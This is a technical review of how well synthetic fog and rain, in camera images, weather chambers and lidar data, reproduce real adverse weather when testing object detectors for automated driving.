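*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) presented a dataset that covers more kinds of sensor, often called DENSE after a European research project. The team drove 10,000 kilometres through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car carried a pair of colour cameras, two lidars, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which flashes infrared light and opens its shutter only when the reflection from a chosen distance is due. A tester can therefore check synthetic camera fog and synthetic lidar fog against real recordings of the same moment on the same road.

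The car recorded 1.4 million frames, and annotators labelled every hundredth. The labelled set has about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in rain or snow. At ten frames per second, the labelled frames are ten seconds apart, so the 1,000 dense-fog frames represent less than three hours of driving. Frames from one drive share a road, a fog bank and often the same vehicle ahead, so a tester should calculate margins of error by recording, not by frame. Bijelic and colleagues also split the training and test data by recording, keeping whole recordings of 5 to 60 minutes together.

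The complete dataset has about 100,000 labelled objects in 13,500 frames, roughly seven per frame. That average includes the clear-weather frames and a chamber recording, so it is a poor guide to the number of pedestrians in dense fog. Calculating a miss rate for those pedestrians requires counting them separately.

Annotators judged the fog by eye, calling it light when visibility fell below one kilometre and dense when it fell below 100 metres. The car's weather station measured temperature, wind and humidity, none of which gives the MOR. These classes are wide. In light fog, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 86% of its contrast at an MOR of one kilometre but only 22% at 100 metres. In dense fog it keeps less than 22%, and only 0.7% at an MOR of 30 metres. A tester who sets the simulator to "light fog" can thus produce nearly any drop ratio by choosing the MOR within that class.

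Bijelic and colleagues put fog that came with rain or snow into the rain or snow class, then merged those two classes for their experiments. Someone who adds only falling streaks to clear images and compares the performance loss with that on the merged class would be faulting the streaks for not reproducing the effects of fog and snow.

DENSE also includes 35,000 frames recorded in a weather chamber, in day and night lighting, at measured visibilities (MOR) of 30, 40 and 50 metres. Annotators labelled 1,500 of them. All three visibilities count as dense fog, so the chamber frames cannot be used to calibrate a simulator for light fog. Thick fog is also rare on the road. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for 0.01% of typical driving in North America.

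### How a fog chamber works

The operators place the objects and record them in clear air, then fill the hall with water droplets until almost nothing is visible. They stop producing fog and let it thin while the sensors record, waiting for each visibility level rather than setting it directly. An instrument measures how much light a beam loses as it passes through the air and converts the loss into a meteorological optical range (MOR), which the operators match to each frame by time stamp.

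The great advantage of a weather chamber is that nothing in the scene moves, so the clear and foggy recordings show the same dummy in the same place and differences in traffic cannot affect the real drop. Once the MOR is known, the simulator's only other input is distance, which a laser scanner can measure before the fog is added. *ScatterNeRF* (2023) had to derive distance from pairs of camera images for its 2,678 foggy road images, but for its 903 chamber images it used a survey scanner that recorded about 157 million points per scan. If computed fog doesn't match the real fog in the chamber, an error in distance is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

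The MOR reading is less certain than it looks. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues describe ten fog runs in the indoor hall at CARISSMA, with visibility rising from about 8 to 100 metres in around ten minutes. Fog touching the cold floor and walls set layers of air moving, which made the reading fluctuate, so they advise averaging it over at least 30 seconds. If visibility rose evenly, it would change by nearly five metres in that time, which matters much more when visibility is 10 metres than when it is 100.

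One of their results shows why this is a concern. They ran the detector YOLO11x on a pedestrian dummy 10 metres away. Its confidence was 0.89 when visibility was about 30 metres and the dummy should have kept 37% of its contrast. It was still 0.83 when visibility was about 10 metres and the dummy should have kept 5%. The detector may work very well on faint but large figures, or the air between the camera and the dummy may have been clearer than the air at the instrument, which measures visibility in one spot. The experiment used a single dummy and recorded confidence instead of a miss rate, so it can't show which explanation is right.

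*SynFog* (2024) used a very small chamber, a glass box 1.5 metres long and half a metre wide and high. An ultrasonic atomiser made the mist, two fans spread it and a laser measured its density. *SynFog* also recreated the box in the rendering program Blender, with the same lamps, objects and camera, and compared how colours changed in the real and rendered images as the fog thinned.

Such a box works because light loss depends on the product of the attenuation coefficient and the distance. A car 50 metres away in fog with an MOR of 100 metres has lost as much contrast as an object 1.5 metres away in mist with an MOR of 3 metres. The box is therefore useful for checking a simulator's optics, but it is too small to hold a car, so it can't be used to test whether a detector would miss one.

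### Where chamber fog differs from fog on a road

Two fogs with the same MOR can contain droplets of different sizes, because finer droplets need less water to block the same amount of light. Matching the MOR therefore ensures the correct direct loss of visible light, but not the correct pattern of scattered light. A droplet scatters part of the light into a cone around its original direction. For green light, the cone extends to about 4 degrees for a droplet 10 micrometres across and about 20 degrees for one 2 micrometres across. Droplet size therefore changes the glow around a headlamp and the blurring of edges, even when the measured visibility is the same.

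Lidar adds another difficulty because its wavelength and geometry differ from those used to measure visibility. Infrared and visible light fade at nearly the same rate when droplets are much larger than the wavelength, but not when they are about a micrometre in size. The share of light that returns straight to the sensor also varies with droplet size. A simulator tuned to lidar backscatter in a chamber may therefore need different settings to match a road with the same MOR.

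Droplet sizes probably also change during a run. In still air, a droplet 20 micrometres across falls about 7 metres in ten minutes, while one of 10 micrometres falls less than 2 metres. The larger droplets reach the floor first, and evaporation shrinks those still in the air. Fog at 100 metres' visibility late in a run is then thinner than the fog at 20 metres and has a different mix of droplet sizes. A plot of a detector's score against visibility would combine the effects of both changes. Measuring droplet sizes throughout the run would separate them.

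The length of the hall imposes a different limit. On a road with an MOR of 200 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast. A hall with room for targets up to 50 metres away can produce the same loss by doubling the fog's density, but the car then appears twice as wide and twice as high, giving the detector four times as many pixels. Chamber results at matched contrast could therefore make fog look less harmful than it is on a road, where the faint objects are also small.

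A hall also differs from a road in its lighting and background. Outdoors, daylight reaches the fog from the whole sky, and fog continues behind the object until it hides everything. In a hall, light comes through a roof or from lamps, and a wall stands behind the target. A wall 50 metres from the camera keeps 22% of its contrast at an MOR of 100 metres, and it sends an echo back to a lidar. The standard formula for computed fog assumes one uniform atmospheric light, so it may fail in a hall for reasons that don't apply on roads.

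The scenes are also sparse. Fadl and colleagues recorded a stationary ball, vehicle and pedestrian dummy at ten distances from 5 to 50 metres. They took 29,404 images in fog, all of the same three objects. Taking so many images reduces the effect of camera noise but does little to show how well a system would perceive other pedestrians. Their hall had no wind or dust, a difference from the real world that they say later work should examine.

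### Depth measurements in chamber fog

*Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (Gruber, Bijelic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what a weather chamber can measure. It benchmarks depth estimation, which gives the distance to each point in an image, information a vehicle needs for braking. The team built four scenes in the Cerema chamber in France, using mannequins for people: a pedestrian zone, a residential area, a construction site and a motorway. Part of the chamber is a greenhouse, which the operators left transparent for daylight or covered with a black tarpaulin for night.

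A survey scanner measured the clear scenes in scans of about five minutes each, and the combined points were about 3 millimetres apart. The team then let the fog thin out three times and took samples at 17 visibility levels, from 20 to 100 metres in 5-metre steps. They also took samples in rain at 15 and 55 mm/h. They collected ten samples of each scene in each condition, by day and night, for a total of 1,600.

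In clear daylight, the lidar had the smallest average error of the five methods they compared, but fog with an MOR of 50 metres reversed that.

| Method | Growth in average depth error, clear day to 50 m visibility |
|---|---|
| Stereo cameras, neural network | 0.45 m |
| Stereo cameras, traditional matching | 0.84 m |
| Lidar completed with a camera image | 2.47 m |
| Lidar with gaps filled in | 5.17 m |

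Stereo methods match details between two images and calculate distance from how far each detail shifts, which still works at reduced contrast. The lidar recorded many points in empty air, and the methods that relied on it could not separate these from points on objects. Part of the 5.17 metres may come from the processing, because Gruber and colleagues filled each gap in the lidar image with the nearest measured value, so one false point could spread over a whole patch.

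This reversal is more useful for judging synthetic fog than the exact errors are. Gruber and colleagues attribute the collapse to false points, so a simulator that dims a lidar's echoes without adding false points would leave out that cause and might keep lidar in first place. However, the benchmark does not measure how often pedestrians are missed. Its average counts a two-metre depth error on a wall the same as one on a person.

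In rain, the lidar's performance already fell noticeably at 15 mm/h, while both stereo methods stayed relatively stable. How well this result applies to real roads depends on the kind of rain the nozzles produced.

### Nominal and measured rainfall at two facilities

The measurements at CARISSMA and PAVIN in the previous section came from ROADVIEW, a European project on automated driving in bad weather. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists a reference dataset of measured weather characteristics among the project's results. According to ROADVIEW, PAVIN can produce heavier rain than CARISSMA, but over shorter distances, and it also produces fog. The project's page *Test Sites* gives target distances of 27, 55, 82 and 109 metres for the outdoor site at CARISSMA. The longest of these is about twice the longest distance in the indoor hall.

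The gap between the nominal and measured rain rates varies with the setting, so no single correction factor would work even within one facility. At CARISSMA, the measured average was 87% of the nominal rate at 10 mm/h, 70% at 25 mm/h and 62% at 50 mm/h. At PAVIN, the lowest setting, 17 mm/h, produced 12% too much rain, and the three higher settings produced about 20% too little. Correcting a published result that gives only the nominal rate therefore requires a measurement at that setting, preferably with the same nozzles.

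The rain at CARISSMA was lighter than its nominal rate, so a simulator set to that rate appears to over-predict the rain's effects, even if it simulates rain correctly.

An average also doesn't show how rainfall varies from place to place. Xia and colleagues measured rainfall in a one-lane test hall with overhead nozzles, on its "drizzle" setting. They used 45 points, on five parallel lines of nine, across a strip 2.4 metres wide. The average rainfall was 6.4 mm/h on the driest line and 15.8 mm/h on the wettest. Moving a dummy sideways by a metre or two could therefore change the rain falling on it more than changing the official setting.

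### Scoring the drops

For the realism score, Xia and colleagues sorted the drops at each point into a table with 32 classes of size and 32 of falling speed. The reference table averaged the closest natural samples, normally within 10% of the point's rainfall, from a year of one-minute measurements in Zhengzhou, China. The score for a point is

realism = S^ξ · (1 − λ₁e₁ − λ₂e₂)

S is the structural similarity of the two tables, a measure from image comparison based on their averages, their spread and how they vary together. The exponent ξ controls how strongly S counts. e₁ is the share of occupied cells that are empty in natural rain, and e₂ is the share in which the counts differ greatly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for e₁ and e₂.

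In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. Some points in the hall showed this pattern, but others had many small, slow drops whose speed had little to do with their size. Xia and colleagues suggest that the nozzles sprayed the water too finely or that drops broke up as they fell. The wettest places were not reliably the most realistic, so a rain gauge could not have identified the realistic ones.

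Weighting by these scores put the equivalent rainfall below the plain average on every line but IV. Line VI lies between IV and V.

| Line | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rainfall (mm/h) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
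| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

On line II, the weighting lowered the figure by 2.65 mm/h because the drops tended to be least like natural rain at the points with the heaviest rain. On line IV, it made almost no difference. The two preferred lines, IV and VI, have narrow bands and moderate realism.

Xia and colleagues checked against real rain using RainSense, a set of 728 multi-sensor recordings with dummies at 20 and 40 metres. In the hall, they placed a standard dummy 20 metres from the same model of lidar used in RainSense. The uncertainty band widened in proportion to how far the lidar's response fell outside the RainSense range for similar rainfall.

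Line V gave the most puzzling result. Its drops were the most natural, yet the lidar returned far more points from the dummy than in natural rain. Either the realism score leaves out something that affects lidar, or the rain on the measured strip did not represent the rain along the whole beam. The second is hard to exclude because the strip was 7.2 metres long and the dummy stood 20 metres away. Unless the other nozzles repeated the same pattern, nearly two thirds of the beam passed through unmeasured rain.

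### What the uncertainty bands leave out

The figure of ± 0.31 mm/h for line IV looks remarkably precise. It starts as a standard error, which describes how well an average is known, and not as a range that contains the rain at most points. Xia and colleagues then multiply it by two factors:

Δ_final = φ_lidar · φ_realism · Δ

Δ is the standard error from the variation along the line. The factors φ_realism and φ_lidar exceed 1 if the drops or the lidar's response are too unlike those in natural rain. Because these factors multiply Δ, they have no effect when Δ is zero. A line with perfectly even rain would therefore have a band of zero width, however unnatural the drops. Adding the separate sources of error instead would avoid this.

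The starting value also seems too small. Rainfall at the nine points on line IV had a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm/h, so nine independent points of equal weight would give a standard error of 1.9 / √9, or 0.63 mm/h. Xia and colleagues report 0.18 mm/h before the two corrections and 0.31 mm/h after them. The realism weights may explain some of the difference. The method's interpolation between measured points is probably another reason, because it increases the number of values without adding information.

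Interpolation affects line VI even more, because all its rainfall figures come from the lines on either side. Averaging two uneven lines smooths out their peaks, so some of the steadiness that made line VI look like a good choice may come from the averaging. New drop measurements on that line would show whether it does.

The bands also don't account for a systematic fault in the drop-counting instrument or for changes in the rain from one day to the next. The reference drops come from a single city, and the lidar check involves one sensor model at one distance. A camera might respond differently to the same drops, especially if they collect on its lens.

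The method also has no data from natural heavy rain to compare against, because both the Zhengzhou measurements and RainSense stop at 20 mm/h. The 55 mm/h setting in the depth benchmark, four of the five rain settings used by Fadl and colleagues, and most of those at PAVIN are above that limit. At these settings, a tester can measure how much water falls, but would need recordings of natural downpours to check whether the drops and the sensor's response to them are realistic.

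## Synthetic fog in camera images

Most methods for adding synthetic fog to camera images use an equation that the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder introduced in 1924. Its inputs are a fog-free image, the distance to everything in it, a fog density and a fog colour. *FogDrive* (July 2026) applies the equation to rendered scenes at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds fog to KITTI photographs, making it thicker with distance, at visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 metres.

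### The scattering model

Consider a ray of light that travels through fog from an object to the camera. The model uses these quantities:

- J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air.
- I is the brightness it has in fog.
- d is the distance to the object in metres.
- β is the attenuation coefficient.
- A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it.

In a thin slice of air of thickness ds, droplets remove a share β·ds of the ray's light. They also scatter some daylight into the ray. How much they add follows from the definition of A. Fog that already hides everything looks no different with one more slice in front of it, so a slice must add exactly what it removes from a ray of brightness A, which is β·A·ds. For a ray of brightness I, the net change is

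dI/ds = β·(A − I)

The ray starts at J and drifts towards A. Solving over the distance d gives

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

This is the equation from the first section, with J, A and d in place of R, L and ℓ. The derivation assumes that the droplets are spread evenly, that the same daylight reaches every slice, and that light scattered out of the ray never reaches the camera by another route.

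As an example, a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 50 metres from the camera in fog with an MOR of 150 metres. The attenuation coefficient is 2.996 / 150, or about 0.02 per metre, and t is exp(−0.02 × 50), or about 0.37. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose the coat is 0.10, the road at the pedestrian's feet is 0.30 and the airlight is 0.80. In fog, the coat becomes 0.10 × 0.37 + 0.80 × 0.63 = 0.541, and the road becomes 0.615. Both are light grey, and the difference between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.074.

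The equation describes light, but image files store light levels on a curve, known as gamma, that gives dark tones more of the range. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that fog-removal methods need to undo this curve, and that its exact value for the Cityscapes photographs is unknown. Adding fog has the same problem. Suppose the values above are stored values and the curve has the common exponent of 2.2. Converting them to light, applying the equation and converting back gives 0.651 for the coat and 0.669 for the road. The difference is 0.018, about a quarter of the 0.074 obtained without the conversion. A simulator that skips the conversion gives dark objects too much contrast and should under-predict how often a detector misses them. For objects about as bright as the fog, skipping it makes little difference.

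### How Foggy Cityscapes adds fog to a photograph

Sakaridis and colleagues made the Foggy Cityscapes dataset from Cityscapes, and it became a standard reference for later fog generators. Most of their work went into repairing the distances estimated from pairs of photographs.

The repair starts by rejecting any distance for which the two matching pixels differ in colour by more than 12 steps out of 255. The software then divides the image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and treats each patch as a flat surface. Where at least 60% of a patch's pixels have a usable distance, it fits a plane through them. Every other patch borrows the plane of a reliable patch, which the software selects by minimising

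E = (difference in average colour)² + α·(distance between patch centres)²

where α sets how much position counts relative to colour. A hole in a grey wall therefore takes its distance from grey wall close by. A final filter smooths the transmission t while trying to keep the outlines visible in the photograph.

Synthetic fog should be calculated from the distance light travels to the camera, but driving datasets usually give depth, which is measured straight ahead from the image plane. Converting depth to distance is easy to overlook, and it matters for objects at the side, whose light reaches the camera along a slanted line. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*. For an object 30 degrees off centre, the true path is 15% longer than the depth, so using depth directly would make the fog at the sides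 of the picture too thin.

To estimate the airlight, the software picks a pixel that is bright in all three colour channels, on the assumption that it shows the sky. Sometimes the pixel shows something else, and some photographs have no visible sky. Sunny scenes also gave poor fog because their hard shadows remained. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only photographs with an overcast sky and an airlight pixel that annotators had labelled as sky. Of 3,475 finely labelled photographs, 550 passed, so a tester who fogs the full set is using mostly images that the method's makers rejected.

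The attenuation coefficient is uniform across each fogged image. The dataset comes in five versions with coefficients of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. The bias from inherited labels is largest in the densest version, where an object 100 metres away keeps 0.25% of its contrast. At that distance, pure black and pure white would differ by less than one of the 256 grey levels in a typical image file.

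### Fog that ignores distance

Many robustness tests use a cruder fog that lays a random cloudy pattern over the photograph without accounting for how far away objects are. This fog is one of the common corruptions, a set of 15 computer-generated image defects with five severity levels each.

According to the equation, fog with an MOR of 150 metres leaves an object with 82% of its contrast at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 14% at 100 metres. A veil that leaves 37% everywhere would be right only at 50 metres. It would predict too many misses among nearby pedestrians, who matter most for emergency braking, and too few among distant cars. These errors could cancel out in an average score. The severity steps also have no physical unit, so a tester can't match them to a measured visibility.

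### Contrast measurements in the Cerema chamber

In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) compared the equation with real fog in the 30-metre-long Cerema chamber. They moved three plain targets, reflecting 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a car with its high beams on and recorded how bright each target appeared to the camera. As the fog thickened, the 90% target grew darker, the 5% target grew brighter and the 50% target stayed about the same. The equation predicts this pattern if the airlight is about as bright as the middle target.

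They repeated the test with droplets averaging 2 and 6 micrometres across, and the results agreed within the error bars. This supports matching camera fog by visibility alone. However, their contrast figures come from targets only 5 to 10 metres away, and the average brightness of a plain target doesn't measure blurring at its edges.

They also fitted the equation to the measurements at visibilities of 50 to 60 metres, taking β from the chamber's visibility reading. They got a good fit only after giving the airlight its own attenuation coefficient and shifting the distances, because the headlamps lit the targets unevenly. The equation then had four adjustable numbers to match a smooth curve, so the close fit shows only that an equation of this shape can describe the data, which is easier than predicting them.

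None of this measures missed objects. The closest thing to a detector test is the CARISSMA experiment with a pedestrian dummy, described in the previous section.

The equation fails more clearly when another car faces the camera. Bijelic and colleagues placed one in the chamber with its high beams on. The fog was thinner than in their test without oncoming lights (visibility of 50 to 60 metres instead of 30 to 40), but the camera image showed large blobs of light, and people could not make out objects in front of or near the oncoming car. The equation cannot produce this glow because it uses a single constant airlight. Fog added to a night photograph this way would only veil the headlamps and leave a pedestrian beside them far too visible, so the test should badly under-predict failures at night.

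### What else the equation leaves out

Real fog is patchy, so a synthetic test that uses uniform fog can predict too few misses or too many. Suppose half the lines of sight in a scene have an attenuation coefficient of 0.01 per metre and half have 0.03. Objects at 50 metres then keep 61% or 22% of their contrast, an average of 41%, whereas uniform fog with the average coefficient leaves slightly less, 37%. A detector that needs 30% of the original contrast would find every object in the uniform fog but only half of them in the patchy fog, so the test would predict too few misses. If the detector needed 40%, it would miss every object in the uniform fog but only half in the patchy fog, and the test would predict too many. Some fog generators vary the density at random, but a tester would still need to know how patchy real fog is.

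With the scattering pattern that *SynFog* simulates, about 40% of scattered light stays within 10 degrees of its original direction. Some of it reaches the camera from a slightly wrong angle and adds a blurred copy of the scene to the sharp but faint image from unscattered light. The equation leaves out this copy because it treats all scattered light as uniform haze. The copy should add a little contrast to a large object such as a lorry, so the equation makes the object too faint. Near bright lamps or a bright gap in the fog, the blur spreads light over darker areas nearby, and the equation underestimates how much contrast is lost.

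Sensor noise is probably a larger omission in thick fog. The number of photons reaching a pixel fluctuates by about its square root. Suppose a pixel in a clear image collects 10,000 electrons, with a noise of 100, and a pedestrian differs from the road by 2,000 electrons, or 20 times the noise. Real fog with a transmission of 5% reduces the difference to 100, but the pixel still collects much light from the haze, so the noise stays near 100 and the pedestrian almost disappears. Computed fog multiplies everything in the clear photograph by 0.05, including the noise. The difference falls to 100 and the noise to 5, so the difference is still 20 times the noise, apart from rounding. A neural network can use detail too faint for a person to notice, so the test should under-predict failures. *SynFog* shows a real photograph in which the densest parts of the fog are the noisiest after contrast enhancement.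 Its simulation therefore adds the noise of a particular phone camera after the fog.

Errors in distance can make a pedestrian easier or harder to detect. At an MOR of 150 metres, a pedestrian 20 metres away has a transmission of 0.67 and a building 100 metres away has 0.14. If smoothing mixes the two values at the pedestrian's outline, it can either leave an artificial halo that helps the detector or hide a thin arm or leg. Sakaridis, Dai and colleagues (2018) found in *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* that the filter in Foggy Cityscapes also copied surface patterns, such as markings on a wall, into the fog. Their replacement used human-made labels to find the true edges between objects.

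Fog generators can also misjudge the distance to the sky. The May 2026 paper on the fog generator Clear2Fog reports that a method for filling gaps in lidar distances placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away in one scene. At an MOR of 150 metres, the blue sky would then keep about 40% of its contrast, while a building 100 metres away would nearly disappear. The image would look very wrong, but the error affects an area with few objects that a car must avoid.

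Adding synthetic fog to a sunny photograph also leaves in sharp shadows that real fog would soften, because light in fog comes from all directions. The dark shadow under a car survives at reduced contrast and may help a detector find the car, so the test should under-predict failures. Clear2Fog does not soften shadows either. Moisture can also reach the camera. When Sakaridis and colleagues recorded real fog around Zurich, dew blurred the images from a camera mounted outside, so they moved it behind the windscreen. A simulator that models only the air between camera and object leaves out this blur.

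### Foggy Driving and Foggy Zurich

These errors partly cancel, and no calculation shows the net error. Tests on real fog could measure it, but the early datasets were built for another purpose. Sakaridis and colleagues took 51 of the 101 images in Foggy Driving with a phone and collected the other 50 from the web. The images have no visibility readings or clear-weather photographs of the same places, so they cannot be used to measure how much real fog lowers performance. They can be used to test whether training on synthetic fog helps in real fog, and at what density.

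A segmentation model trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 34.9% mIoU on Foggy Driving. Further training on synthetic fog raised the score to 37.6% with visibility set at 600 metres, 37.8% at 300 metres and 36.1% at 150 metres. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that most of the real images in Foggy Driving show light or medium fog. They also tested an object detector on the 33 finely labelled images. Training it on the lightest fog raised AP for cars from 30.5% to 35.3% but left AP for people at 10.3%.

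Foggy Zurich has denser fog. Sakaridis and colleagues extracted 3,808 images from four video recordings and labelled 16 of the foggiest. They left out pixels they could not classify through the fog, so the labelling bias described earlier applies here too. The segmentation model RefineNet, trained on clear images, scored 32.0%. Training on computed fog with a visibility of 600 metres raised the score to 33.9%, but training at 300 metres lowered it to 30.2%.

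The denser synthetic fog did not prepare models better for dense real fog, as it should have if synthetic fog were equally realistic at every density. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that the mismatch with real fog grows with density. Hahner and colleagues also found that training at visibilities of 100 and 50 metres sometimes gave worse results than no fog training. Labels carried over from the clear images may contribute, because they teach a model to label objects hidden by the fog. The comparison also used only 16 images, and on 21 densely foggy images from Foggy Driving the two densities gave almost the same score.

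Computed fog worked better for ranking images by fog density. In the Foggy Zurich study, a neural network learned to estimate β by training only on computed fog, then ranked the real images from lightest to densest. People who compared pairs of these images agreed with its ranking 89.3% of the time, although the pairs excluded images of similar density. Nobody checked the network's estimates against a visibility meter, so it can't yet supply the MOR that severity matching requires.

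Adding real foggy images to the training data helped more. In the same study, a model trained on light synthetic fog labeled 1,556 lightly foggy images from Foggy Zurich, then was trained further on those images and on denser synthetic fog. With the improved edge filter, its score on Foggy Zurich rose from 33.4% to 37.9%. On the densely foggy images from Foggy Driving, which came from other cameras, it rose only from 32.8% to 34.3%. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning the Zurich camera and streets.

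Hahner and colleagues tested how much the distance errors matter. They added the same kind of fog to Synscapes, a set of 25,000 rendered street scenes with exact distances, to create Foggy Synscapes. To compare it with Foggy Cityscapes, they trained RefineNet further on 498 images from each. They tested on Foggy Zurich, which had grown to 40 images. Scores are in mIoU.

| Further training | Foggy Driving | Foggy Zurich |
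|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | 34.6% |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 46.1% | 36.9% |
| Foggy Synscapes | 48.6% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.7% | 41.4% |

Hahner and colleagues attribute the improvement to better fog. The new scenes may also have helped, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained further on clear Synscapes images, which would separate the two effects. Although the average score improved, the IoU for people on Foggy Driving fell from 60.9% without fog training to 59.3% with Foggy Cityscapes and 55.5% with Foggy Synscapes. Synthetic fog that improves the average score therefore may not reproduce how real fog hides pedestrians.

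### Clear2Fog and the preference for realistic-looking fog

Mohamed and Huang built Clear2Fog for *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. It keeps Koschmieder's equation but changes its two inputs, the distances and the airlight. A neural network called Depth Pro estimates distance from a single photograph and correctly places the sky thousands of metres away. It is less accurate closer to the car. On KITTI, its typical error was 3.9 metres, compared with 1.9 metres for the gap-filling method it replaced. In fog with an MOR of 150 metres, its average relative error of 15% would change the transmission at 50 metres from 0.37 to either 0.32 or 0.43.

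Mohamed and Huang measured the airlight in more than 2,000 real foggy photographs. Its average brightness was 0.64 in DENSE and 0.86 in ACDC, and its colour was nearly neutral in both datasets. Clear2Fog limits the airlight to this range and makes it grey, which prevents the blue fog that other generators produce under a clear sky.

In the preference study mentioned earlier, 22 participants each viewed 20 scenes. For each scene, they saw a clear KITTI photograph with two foggy versions and chose the more realistic one. Both versions had the same visibility, but one came from Clear2Fog and the other from Multifog KITTI, an older set of 7,481 images with visibilities from 20 to 80 metres. Participants chose Clear2Fog in 92.95% of the 440 judgements and largely agreed with one another. The study did not include a photograph of real fog, so it measured which image better fitted people's idea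 of fog.

Detector results showed no such preference. Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on each kind of fog, then trained it further on real fog images from DENSE and tested it on others from the same dataset. They repeated each run three times.

| Computed fog used first | mAP in real fog |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2553 ± 0.0023 |
| Clear2Fog, 50 m | 0.2587 ± 0.0107 |
| Clear2Fog, 20–80 m | 0.2720 ± 0.0139 |
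| Multifog KITTI, with new distances | 0.2787 ± 0.0107 |

The fog that people liked less had the highest average, but its lead over the mixed Clear2Fog version is smaller than the variation between runs. Mohamed and Huang conclude that people judge colour and whether the whole scene is consistent, while detectors rely on the features that identify an object. This is plausible, since a strange sky can make a picture look unrealistic without changing the outline of a car.

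The human study used Multifog KITTI with its original distances, but for the detection test Mohamed and Huang remade its images with Depth Pro, so that the two kinds of fog differed only in airlight. If people had mainly objected to the badly fogged sky and background, the remake had already removed what they disliked. The test shows that a more natural airlight did not measurably help the detector, but not whether the whole improvement that people saw would have helped.

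Mohamed and Huang also tested the original Multifog KITTI images and Clear2Fog images made from the Waymo Open Dataset, a large American driving dataset. With standard settings, training first on any of this synthetic fog gave a lower score in real fog than omitting that step. A learning rate ten times higher reversed this, with gains of up to 0.0117 mAP from Multifog KITTI and 0.0057 from Clear2Fog. They compared the learning rates on the test images themselves, so both gains may be slightly inflated.

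### Why the scores on real DENSE fog were so low

Mohamed and Huang also ran the test most relevant to prediction. They trained a detector on 270,000 Waymo images, either clear or with computed fog, and tested it on 1,140 real foggy images from DENSE without further training. All scores are in mAP.

| Training images | Clear Waymo | Waymo with computed fog, 150 m | Real fog, DENSE |
|---|---|---|---|
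| Clear | 0.3350 | 0.2636 | 0.0653 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.2927 | 0.3191 | 0.0630 |
| Fog at 50–300 m | 0.3079 | 0.3193 | 0.0590 |

In synthetic fog, the detectors trained on fog did much better than the one trained on clear images, but in real fog they did slightly worse. A developer who relied on the synthetic test would have chosen a slightly worse detector for real fog, although all three were nearly useless on DENSE.

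One possible reason is that the detectors learned patterns from the computed fog that don't hold in real fog. Another is that fog training made the detectors worse in clear conditions, lowering the score on clear Waymo images by 0.03 to 0.04. If many of the DENSE images show only light fog, that loss could outweigh the benefit. This second reason doesn't explain why the detector trained on mixed fog did worst, since it lost less on clear images than the one trained at 150 metres.

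The clear-trained detector scored 0.3350 on clean images and 0.2636 in synthetic fog, a drop of 0.071. Its DENSE score was 0.270 below its clean score, but the two datasets also differ in camera, location (American versus northern European streets), annotators and labeling rules. Dividing the synthetic drop by the DENSE drop gives 0.26, which is therefore not a valid drop ratio and does not show that synthetic fog causes only a quarter of the real damage.

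The detector trained directly on real DENSE fog shows how much these changes matter. It scored 0.2553, about four times as high as the Waymo detectors, after training on roughly 800 images compared with Waymo's 270,000. The foggy images therefore still contained enough information for a detector to reach that score. The comparison is not exact, because the score comes from a part of the 1,140 images that was not used to train the detector, and because training on DENSE exposed it to fog as well as to the camera and labels. Detectors trained on KITTI support the same conclusion, since changing the training weather made almost no difference to their scores, which were 0.0603 after training on clear images and 0.0597 after training on Multifog KITTI.

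The clear-trained Waymo detector's score on clear DENSE images is missing, although the dataset has thousands of such images. If that score were 0.10, for example, the change of dataset would account for 0.235 of the loss and the real fog for only 0.035. The drop ratio would then be 2, so computed fog would appear to over-predict the loss. But as a share of its own clean score, the synthetic drop would be 21% and the real one 35%, so computed fog would appear to under-predict it. With clean scores this far apart, the answer depends on the measure used. Adding the computed fog to the clear DENSE images, as suggested earlier for ACDC, would give both drops the same clean score.

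## Synthetic fog in lidar data

Fog can make a lidar record a point in empty air instead of on a car, so a simulator has to weaken the real echoes by the right amount and put false points in the right places.

### Two echoes from one pulse

A pulse that passes through fog and then hits a car sends back two overlapping echoes. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, describe what comes back from range R as

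H(R) = exp(−2αR) · ξ(R) / R² · [β·U(R₀ − R) + β₀·δ(R − R₀)]

- α is the attenuation coefficient, which the camera equation calls β. The 2 is there because the light crosses the fog twice.
- R² accounts for the returning light spreading out.
- ξ(R) is the share of the lit area that the receiver can see. It rises from 0 at the sensor to 1 within about two metres.
- β is the backscattering coefficient, which measures how much light each metre of fog returns. U is 1 in front of the object and 0 behind it.
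- β₀ measures how strongly the object reflects, and δ places its whole echo at the object's distance, R₀.

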